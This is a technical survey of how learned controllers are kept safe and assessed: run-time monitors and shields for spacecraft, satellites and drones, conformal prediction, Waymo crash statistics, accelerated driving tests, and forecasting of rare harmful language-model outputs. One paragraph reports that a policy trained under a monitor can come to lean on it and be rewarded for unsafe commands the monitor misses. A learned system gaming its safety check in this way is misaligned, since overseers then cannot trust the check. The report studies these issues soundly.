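At 11 metres, the monitor accepts a command to coast but rejects one to accelerate. Every command the monitor accepts, and every second of full braking, leaves the spacecraft in a state from which the backup can recover. A spacecraft that starts in such a state therefore stays in one, whatever commands the policy outputs.

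A monitor must check whether the spacecraft has room to slow down, as well as whether its next position is clear of the target. A spacecraft 5 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second will still be 4 metres away a second later, but it needs 9.6 metres to slow down. Hobbs and colleagues write the switching rule as a test of whether the vehicle will remain in a "safe set" of states. The rule works only if the backup can keep the vehicle in that set from every state in it.

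The docking condition is an explicit monitor, because the engineer derives the formula in advance. An implicit monitor simulates the path the vehicle would take under the backup controller from the predicted state and checks it for safety violations, which helps when nobody can derive a formula. The designer can also choose between switching to the backup and adjusting the policy's command. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) compares the four designs that result from these two choices.

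A design that adjusts commands looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the speed limit is 0.2 + 0.03d, so that it falls as the spacecraft approaches. The unused margin is h = 0.2 + 0.03d − v, and the filter could require that h never shrinks faster than 0.5h per second. Since h changes at a rate of −0.03v − u, this means

u ≤ 0.5h − 0.03v.

At 20 metres, the speed limit is 0.8 m/s. If the spacecraft is moving at 0.7 m/s and the policy commands full thrust of 0.05, the filter reduces the thrust to 0.029. At 0.8 m/s, the filter brakes at about half power. The filter intervenes gradually, whereas the switch in the first example immediately applies full braking.

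The laboratory's system enforces 14 constraints at once. For example, the spacecraft must keep its battery charged, must not point sensitive instruments at the Sun, and must stay on a path that would avoid a collision even if the thrusters lost power. Filters enforce most of these constraints, while a switch enforces limits such as total fuel use, which the filters' equations cannot express. In the prototype interface, operators can rank the constraints and turn some off, so any safety figure would apply only to particular settings.

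### What still needs proof

The docking argument holds for any policy, whether it is a neural network or a random number generator. It depends on the measured distance and speed, the equations of motion, the braking power, and the monitor running on time.

A mistake in any of these can cause a crash even if the monitor follows its rule perfectly. Suppose the thrusters deliver only 80 percent of the assumed braking power. The monitor lets the spacecraft coast at 10.6 metres from the target and starts braking a second later, at 9.6 metres. The spacecraft hits the target at 0.48 m/s, more than twice the safe speed.

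Functional safety standards treat the monitor similarly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, engineers can treat a learned component as having no safety role if an independent monitor guards it, but they must then develop the monitor to the level of rigour originally required of the component.

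This is usually a good trade, because a monitor and a braking rule are much easier to analyse than a neural network. The laboratory and researchers at Stanford did prove directly that a docking network would always reach its target and never crash, from any start within a bounded region. But the proof covered only two-dimensional movement, and Hobbs and colleagues say such methods are limited to small systems with fairly simple dynamics.

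Proving that a backup works can also be hard. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, used a standard feedback controller as the backup for several simulated systems. Their monitor predicts a critical quantity, such as a pendulum's angle, one step ahead and switches if it exceeds a threshold. To check the backup, they use a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which measures how far the state x is from the target. If the matrix M turns the current state into the next one under the backup, then V never increases as long as

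P − MᵀPM

has no negative eigenvalues. The condition held for a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. It failed for a quadcopter moving in three dimensions. Even where it held, the proof applies to simplified linear equations and assumes that the motors can deliver what the backup commands.

The policy flew the three-dimensional quadcopter well. The monitor never had to intervene, so the result provides no evidence that the backup would have worked.

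### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a docking policy proposes an unsafe command in 1 of every 100 decisions, and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe commands. Multiplying these rates gives one missed unsafe command per million decisions, but this is right only if the miss rate holds for the unsafe commands that this policy proposes. Engineers who measured the miss rate on randomly chosen unsafe commands, or on those of an earlier policy, would not know whether it holds for this policy's commands.

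The rates can differ, for example, when the policy and the monitor share a sensor. In the next example, a fault in the distance sensor affects 1 decision in 1,000 and causes both to make errors.

| | Sensor working | Sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Policy proposes an unsafe command | 0.95% | 50% |
| Monitor would miss an unsafe command | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
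| Unsafe commands that get through, per million decisions | 0.5 | 25 |

Averaged over all decisions, the policy is still unsafe 1 time in 100 and the monitor would still miss 1 time in 10,000. But about 25 unsafe commands per million decisions now get past the monitor instead of one. If every miss coincided with an unsafe proposal, the figure would be 100 per million, the same as if the policy were always unsafe.

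With these two rates, a correlation of 0.01 between unsafe proposals and monitor misses raises the result from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. An engineer could hardly rule out such a small correlation by inspecting the design.

The remedy is to measure the monitor's miss rate on the policy's own unsafe proposals. By the zero-failure bound, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such proposals without a miss. The policy produces that many in 3 million decisions, which takes about five weeks at one decision per second. A simulator could produce them much faster, but it would have to include the faults that affect both the policy and the monitor.

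Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because it applies to each decision. At one decision per second, an unsafe command would get through about once every 278 hours, or about once every 11 hours with the shared sensor fault.

Training can also change the first rate. Hobbs and colleagues report that a monitor active during training can guide the policy towards safe behaviour. But unless the reward penalises interventions, the policy comes to depend on the monitor to take over in risky states. The monitor would then have to intervene far more often, and removing it would be dangerous. Training might even reinforce unsafe commands that the monitor fails to recognise, if they bring more reward.

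A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is also very optimistic for some monitors, especially those that check camera images. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the residual hazard (the danger that remains compared with a perfect model) and the loss of system availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to vision-based aircraft landing. Combining a monitor for operating conditions with one for unfamiliar images reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, so more than 60 percent of it remained, and the loss of availability was 0.275.

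### The first learned attitude controller in orbit

On 30 October 2025, a policy trained with RL turned the nanosatellite InnoCube to a commanded orientation. According to *LeLaR*, this was the first time an AI-based controller had done so in orbit. An earlier European project had planned a similar experiment but tested full control by its network only in simulation and on the ground.

The satellite's operators protected it with a monitor called the Safety Cage, which ran separately from the controller. The monitor limited the speed and torque of the three reaction wheels, which turned the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction. It also shut the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, since fast rotation could strain the antennas and interrupt communication. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

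After a shutdown, the satellite stops sending commands to the wheels and drifts until an operator intervenes, rather than switching to its conventional controller. This is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. Drifting also avoids relying on the wheels, which sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after starting. A spacecraft 10 metres from its target and closing at 1 metre per second would need a more active backup.

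The wheel limits protect the satellite even if the measured rotation rate is wrong. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, the published wheel speeds and moments of inertia imply that rotation about two of the axes cannot exceed about 12 degrees per second. Rotation about the third could reach 24, so the satellite still depends on the monitor's rate limit on that axis.

*LeLaR* reports 16 manoeuvres under learned control, one with the first policy and 15 with a version retrained for the tighter safety limits. In all 16, the measured error settled below 1 degree on every axis. The conventional controller achieved this in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres, but its developers had designed it for much looser requirements and had not tuned it for high performance.

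The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the experiments provide some evidence about the policy but none about how well the fallback works in orbit.

The 15 manoeuvres with the retrained policy give a 95 percent upper bound of 18 percent on its probability of failing to settle. This bound assumes independent trials drawn from the operational profile, but six of the manoeuvres were the same turn repeated in one session, and all 15 took place in four sessions. If manoeuvres in the same session tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from four independent trials, which would give a bound of 53 percent.

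The pointing error is also uncertain because the satellite estimated its orientation by adding up rotation rates from its gyroscope, and the policy used the same estimate. If the gyroscope had a constant error of 0.02 degrees per second, the satellite would turn 2 degrees in 100 seconds without any change in the measured pointing error. Gyroscope errors of about that size occurred on one axis in ground tests without temperature correction.

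In six repetitions of one turn, the satellite took an average of 69 seconds to settle, compared with 37 in simulation. The simulator had left out the wheels' slow starts, their failure to respond at low speeds, and sudden jumps in their measured speed. The policy coped with all of these without further training, but a safety case based on the simulated settling time would have been wrong by almost a factor of two.

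*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a later orbital test on another small satellite. A policy trained by RL chose where to point a sensor while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the orbital test, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with real control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

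In orbit, the policy kept the sensor away from the Sun, but after about 1,250 seconds this required turning more than 30 degrees from its assigned direction. A separate statistical monitor, applied to the flight data, predicted declining policy performance from about 900 seconds onward. One successful warning is not enough to establish the monitor's miss rate. The team left evaluation of the safety overrides' performance to future work.

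### Shields that limit the probability of harm

The docking monitor rules out a crash as long as its assumptions hold. When gusts or other traffic make some risk unavoidable, a designer may instead want to keep the probability of harm below a limit. A shield does this for a policy in an MDP by replacing some of the policy's actions with safer ones.

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however small the probability, and never interferes with a policy that is already perfectly safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the permitted probability of harm is above zero, a shield cannot always both enforce that limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it.

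For example, half of a drone's flights might go through valley A and half through valley B. Each valley has a shortcut that causes a crash 2 percent of the time, and the limit is one crash per 100 flights. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one valley, either A or B, crashes on 1 percent of all flights, which is allowed. A policy that takes both shortcuts crashes on 2 percent of all flights, which exceeds the limit.

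When the drone reaches A and the policy chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. Blocking the shortcut may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both valleys will let some policies exceed the limit. The designer has to compromise, for example by allowing the shortcut only in A.

Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of the actions the policy selected. Their program starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the recorded choices and permits each one only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The program can also build the shield while the system is in use, provided it updates the shield only between missions.

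Updating it during a mission can break the guarantee. Whether a drone reaches A or B, the risk allowance would not yet be used up, so the program would permit the shortcut. Each decision looks acceptable, but together they produce a crash rate of 2 percent.

The next table shows results, with a limit of 20 percent, for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety. The δ-shield, an older type of shield, blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest alternative.

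| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of the policy's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| New, updated between missions | 16.0% | 54% |
| New, built in advance from records | 20.0% | 66% |

The δ-shield allowed every action because it evaluates each one separately and doesn't add up the risks. In a power management test, the probability of harm remained 47.9 percent even when the limit was 1 percent.

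The new shields' guarantees hold only if the MDP is fully known, including the correct probability of every transition. The shield built from records used its whole 20 percent allowance, which left no margin for error in these probabilities. In the valley example, if the shortcut actually causes a crash 3 percent of the time, a shield that allows it in one valley permits a crash rate of 1.5 percent, even though every calculation was correct for the model. A designer who is unsure of the probabilities could set the shield's limit well below the acceptable risk.

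### Conformal prediction

Monitors depend on predictions, and engineers can use conformal prediction to put margins around them without knowing how the errors are distributed. Suppose a program predicts an aircraft's airspeed one second ahead. An engineer runs it on 50 flights, takes one error from each, and sorts the errors by size. If the next flight is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking.

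Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, give the general rule. For N earlier cases and a tolerated miss rate ε, the engineer uses the kth smallest error as the margin, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For 50 flights and a miss rate of 10 percent, k is 45.9 rounded up, or 46. If the 46th smallest error is 8 feet per second, the true airspeed will be within 8 feet per second of the prediction with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2 percent.

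Guaranteeing a low miss rate requires a lot of data. With 50 flights, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, because a lower rate would require a 51st error and there are only 50. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 flights.

Feldman and colleagues used the method to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. They calibrated the warning on 50 simulated manoeuvres that had become unsafe, so the guarantee concerns the share of unsafe manoeuvres that the monitor misses, which is the kind of figure required for the fault calculation above. In tests on simulated flights, the measured miss rates were consistent with the guarantee. However, the guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's characteristics come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The manoeuvre was a fixed sequence of pilot inputs,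 and a learned policy could reach unsafe states in other ways.

### The F-16 simulation

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a learned controller for a simulated F-16. The controller set the throttle to hold a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The simulation tracked only airspeed and engine power and kept the rest of the aircraft's state fixed in straight and level flight.

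The experiment compared the policy alone with the policy under each of two shields. In each run, the aircraft was required to stay close to the commanded airspeed for the last few seconds. The simple shield limits how fast the throttle can change. The conformal shield predicts the airspeed up to six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, adds a margin for error, and looks for a throttle setting that meets the requirement even in the worst case within that margin. The table gives the share of 20 runs that met the requirement.

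| Conditions | Permitted airspeed error | Policy alone | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strongest test included a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delays and a sudden change in the commanded airspeed. The success rate was 60 percent with no shield, 75 percent with the simple shield and 95 percent with the conformal shield. The conformal shield probably helps, because a difference as large as the one between 60 and 95 percent would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The evidence that it beats the simple shield is weak, because a difference as large as the one between 75 and 95 percent would arise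 by chance about 18 percent of the time. With 19 successes in 20 runs, the conformal shield's true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but the calibration doesn't support that. They set the tolerated miss rate at 30 percent for each one-step prediction. If the errors at successive steps were independent, all six predictions would stay within their margins only about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent success rate therefore comes from experiments and does not follow from the conformal calculation.

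The stress tests also violated the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration data. The calibration runs used the policy alone under nominal conditions. The tests changed the conditions, and the shield changed the throttle commands, so the aircraft could reach states that were rare in the calibration runs. Wider margins can allow for a limited change, but the engineer then needs a bound on its size.

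Even when the assumption holds, conformal coverage is an average over cases like the calibration data, not a guarantee for each flight. In the airspeed example, suppose that 90 percent of flights are in calm air and 10 percent in gusts. Margins that contain the true airspeed on 94 percent of calm flights but only 54 percent of gusty ones still meet the 90 percent guarantee overall.

The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration flights. About one in nine sets of 50 flights would give margins that miss more than 15 percent of the time, and the engineer could not tell from the 50 flights alone whether theirs was such a set. More calibration flights reduce this variation. Calibrating separately on gusty flights would restore the 90 percent coverage in gusts, but the engineer has to know in advance that gusts matter and collect enough gusty flights.

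## Self-driving cars: evidence from the road and from accelerated testing

The learned F-16 throttle controller was tested in only 20 simulated runs per condition. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on real roads, but outsiders know much less about how their software uses RL than about how the F-16 controller does.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published research on RL. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Adding RL to the imitation of human drivers reduced failures in the most difficult simulated scenarios by more than 38 percent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes training the driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties. Neither publication makes clear how much of the deployed cars'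 behaviour comes from RL.

The cars can also ask human staff for information in unusual situations. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects the whole system, including the staff, and is not a failure rate for a learned policy. Other operators' crash rates are unknown. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

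### Where the 275 million miles come from

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They took the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and assumed that the cars caused no deaths during the test. This is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of missions:

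n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to complete the test, which would show only that their death rate is no worse than the national average. Measuring a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly 1.96/√96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

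Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman similarly estimated, when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, that it would need about 20 years without a death to demonstrate safety. The fleet has since grown much faster than this estimate assumed. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 52 million of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in the preceding six months. But nearly all of this evidence came after the cars had begun carrying passengers, so it could not have informed the original decision to release them.

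### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the results to June 2026. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
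|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for any of these differences. The remaining doubt is mostly about the human benchmark. Waymo calculates it from police reports and mileage records for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

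The serious-injury figure is more fragile because it depends on three crashes. Waymo identifies serious-injury crashes from police reports and leaves out any whose report it cannot obtain in time. Counting three more crashes would lower the reduction only from 95 to 90 percent.

A comparison can also mislead if the two crash rates use different units. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. An operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair human benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile. Using crashes per mile would make the operator look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

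Another common objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, addresses the part about old cars. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

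Waymo staff developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Because the company was studying its own cars, independent work is particularly useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 60 to 76 percent from chance alone.

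The choice of which crashes to count adds more uncertainty. If the researchers had counted 50 percent more crashes, the reduction would have been 53 percent. The results also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. But IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

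*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If a car has far fewer crashes at intersections, they should make up a smaller share of its total, and the results agree with Waymo's on this point. The method cannot detect a change that affects all crash types equally. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear collisions make up 48 percent of injury crashes, against 17 percent for human drivers, because Waymo has reduced them by only about half while reducing injury crashes at intersections by 96 percent.

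### What remains unknown about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have driven nearly that far, but they have been involved in a fatal crash. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so it includes this one.

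The next table gives the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes after 271.3 million miles and the total distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Only three of the crashes in Waymo's comparison caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. At the average US rate, about three people would die over the same distance. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in deaths to no reduction. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

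The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but does not guarantee it. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it cannot show deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains only human drivers' crashes.

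### Carrying miles over to new software

Kalra and Paddock's figure, like any zero-failure bound, assumes a system that does not change, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo pools the data from these versions because smaller samples would give less statistical power, and notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking did the same.

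Pooled data are reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, but they are much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose one release drives 8 million miles before the next replaces it, and is as likely to injure someone as an average human driver. It would have about 30 injury crashes instead of the usual 5. Anyone who looked at that release alone would notice the increase, but in the pooled data the estimated reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82 to 80 percent.

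Even separate figures would not help with deaths, because a release ten times as deadly as the average human driver would still have a 42 percent chance of completing those 8 million miles without a death.

An assessor can reuse evidence from earlier versions of the software by stating how likely each update is to leave the car at least as safe as before. If the assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version meets a safety limit, and 99 percent sure about each update, the guaranteed confidence that the current version meets the limit is 94 percent after one update, 85 percent after ten and 45 percent after fifty. It falls this far because the calculation uses the worst case for how the doubts combine. Driving more miles can restore some of the confidence, at a rate limited by how fast the fleet can accumulate them.

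Waymo sensibly evaluates each candidate release against its own acceptance criteria and uses the road record to check that process. The case for a new release therefore depends on internal tests, and Waymo's safety page gives no failure probabilities from them. He et al. would repeat the whole safety proof after every update, and they know of no effective solution in practical use.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

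Operators always have evidence besides mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine mileage with a prior belief based on, for example, design reviews and simulation.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible death rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of the prior. For example, the assessor might state that the car's death rate is at most ε, a very low value, with probability θ. The method then uses whichever prior fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

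Suppose that the car has driven n miles without a death, and that the assessor wants to know whether its death rate is below a limit p, which is higher than ε. The worst prior allows only two rates:

- With probability θ, the rate is exactly ε. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely, and the record would then count more strongly in the car's favour.
- With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above p. The car then misses the limit, but by so little that a clean record is as likely as it can be for a car that fails.

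Bayes' rule gives the guaranteed confidence:

P(rate ≤ p) ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Here, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is one-tenth of that. The table shows how far the car must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95 percent sure it is at least as safe as the average driver.

| Prior belief that the car is ten times safer | Miles needed |
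|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is safe enough already gives odds of 9 to 1, and 76 million miles of driving raise them only to 19 to 1. A company could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing θ, the prior confidence.

Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference can reply that the 275-million-mile figure also depends on a choice to ignore everything except mileage. Lorenzo Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on that condition, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor must at least state the prior belief as a number, which a regulator can challenge or replace. A weak prior also brings no advantage. In the table, an assessor who starts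 at 50 percent needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The reply is convincing on openness, but the method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, and it uses the assessor's θ as given. Justifying a 90 percent belief that a car is ten times safer than human drivers takes evidence about very rare deaths, which is the evidence that was missing to begin with. Design reviews and simulations may supply some of it, but they seldom come with a calculation that yields the 90 percent figure.

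If a death occurs during the test, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, because the worst prior can put all of the favourable belief on a death rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ask for a minimum death rate that no car could beat. With a minimum of one death in 10 billion miles and a 90 percent prior belief, 271.3 million miles without a death would give 99 percent confidence. One death would reduce the guaranteed confidence to 61 percent, below the assessor's initial 90 percent.

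### Training the traffic to test the car

Simulation can produce test miles much faster than a fleet can, but most of them are uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used RL to train the surrounding vehicles so that the simulated miles would be more informative. The car under test can run any software.

The other vehicles behave like recorded human drivers most of the time. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the self-driving car. As with the simulated humanoid, importance sampling corrects the crash rate for the increased probability of dangerous behavior.

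Training such a network by ordinary RL hardly works, because crashes are so rare that almost every step of the training data contains only noise. Feng and colleagues explain that the variance of the training signal grows exponentially with the rarity of the event. They therefore edit the Markov decision process, removing the states in which nothing critical is happening and connecting the remaining ones directly, which is why the method's name includes the word "dense". If one second in a thousand is critical, an hour of driving shrinks to 3.6 seconds, and the network learns only from those.

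The team tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, adding simulated vehicles to what the car perceived. The method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than ordinary simulated driving. At that rate, 275 million miles of testing would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

The corrected crash rate is an unbiased estimate only of the crash rate under the model of normal traffic. Suppose drivers actually cut in dangerously once every 1,000 miles, but the model assumes once every 3,000. Every crash caused by cutting in then gets a third of the weight it should, and running more tests doesn't correct the error.

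People may also drive differently around a driverless car than around each other, and a model fitted to ordinary human traffic would not capture the difference. Waymo's unusually high share of front-to-rear collisions is a reason to check for this, although it does not show that other drivers behave differently.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. It estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles, and put this at about 2,000 times the human rate. Simulated crash rates like this one are hard to interpret. The planner received perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. It could still be too high if the simulated drivers are more aggressive or less forgiving than real ones.

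The human benchmark also seems to contain the mistake in units described earlier. *TeraSim* uses 1.86 crashes per million miles, which matches the national number of crashes per mile. The number of crashed vehicles is about 3.3 per million miles, according to Waymo. Using that figure, the planner would crash about 1,300 times as often as a human driver. The correction hardly changes the conclusion about this planner, but it could determine whether a car close to human performance passes.

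### Proving a bound on the remaining risk

He et al. argue that developers should stop trying to prove that a self-driving car will never crash, and should instead prove that its residual risk is below a threshold θ and then keep lowering the threshold. They call this target provable probabilistic safety and place it between absolute proof and ordinary simulation. No one has proved that any car on real roads will never crash, and the number of possible situations makes such a proof hopeless for now. Ordinary simulation is feasible but proves nothing about the real car.

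Half the respondents in one survey would accept self-driving cars with a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population". If this means per person per year, and each person rides 10,000 miles a year, the threshold is one crash in 20 billion miles. Demonstrating that rate by road testing alone would take about 60 billion miles without a failure, which is a strong reason to find another kind of proof.

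Their proof has two parts. Formal methods first establish that no failure can occur in a certain set of scenarios, such as ordinary driving in light traffic. Statistical tests then cover the scenarios outside that set, where the developer has to show that

simulated failure rate + sampling error + vehicle gap + environment gap < θ.

The vehicle gap is the error in the failure rate caused by the simulated car behaving differently from the real one. The environment gap is the error caused by differences between simulated and real roads, weather and other drivers. Both are absolute values, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out, and the sum is a true upper bound if each term is one.

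The first part can greatly reduce testing. If formal methods cover 99 percent of driving, only 1 percent needs testing. Demonstrating a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 then takes about 300 failure-free tests drawn from that 1 percent, instead of 30,000 drawn from all driving. But the derivation by He and colleagues shows that this reduces only the sampling error. The two gaps do not shrink, because scenarios in which the car never fails contribute nothing to them.

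Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on the two gaps, and He and colleagues give no measured value for either. Suppose a simulator predicts 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. To prove that the real rate is below the human rate of 1.09, the developer has to show that the errors total less than 0.59. Comparing simulated and real death rates directly would take hundreds of millions of road miles, which would make the simulation unnecessary. The developer can instead measure smaller discrepancies, such as errors in braking distance or in the positions of detected pedestrians. Those measurements help improve the simulator, but converting them into deaths per mile requires another model.

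He and colleagues acknowledge that both gaps are hard to estimate. They suggest comparing scenarios collected in simulation and on the road, and concentrating on the ones where the two differ most. They still rank provable probabilistic safety as equal in reliability to a full proof of safety. Until someone has bounded the gaps, the inequality only lists what a developer would have to prove, and that ranking is not justified.

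The approach looks more practical for common harms. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate its real injury rate to within about 15 percent, so the company could check a simulator's predicted rate fairly precisely. A simulator that passed would deserve some trust for injuries, but it could still be badly wrong about deaths, which may depend on high speeds and unusual events that were involved in very few of those crashes.

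## Language-model agents: when test behaviour may not match use

Language-model agents are programs that follow written instructions by running software tools. Developers first train the underlying language model to predict text, then use RL to reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Waymo can record the traffic its cars encounter and build tests from the recordings. Doing the same for language-model agents is harder because the same agent may repair code for one user and search a company's files for another. There is no agreed operational profile for such agents, and users ask for different things as the models improve.

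### Extrapolating from a small test

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to address this difference in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can produce 9,999 harmless answers and then a harmful one. The paper calls the chance of a harmful output the query's elicitation probability, p. Measuring p shows which queries are more likely to produce a harmful output, even if every answer so far was harmless.

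Each query gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. About 1 in n queries should score as high as the riskiest of n, so S = 1/n and

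ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints −b here, apparently by mistake.) Because a is negative, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p by the same factor.

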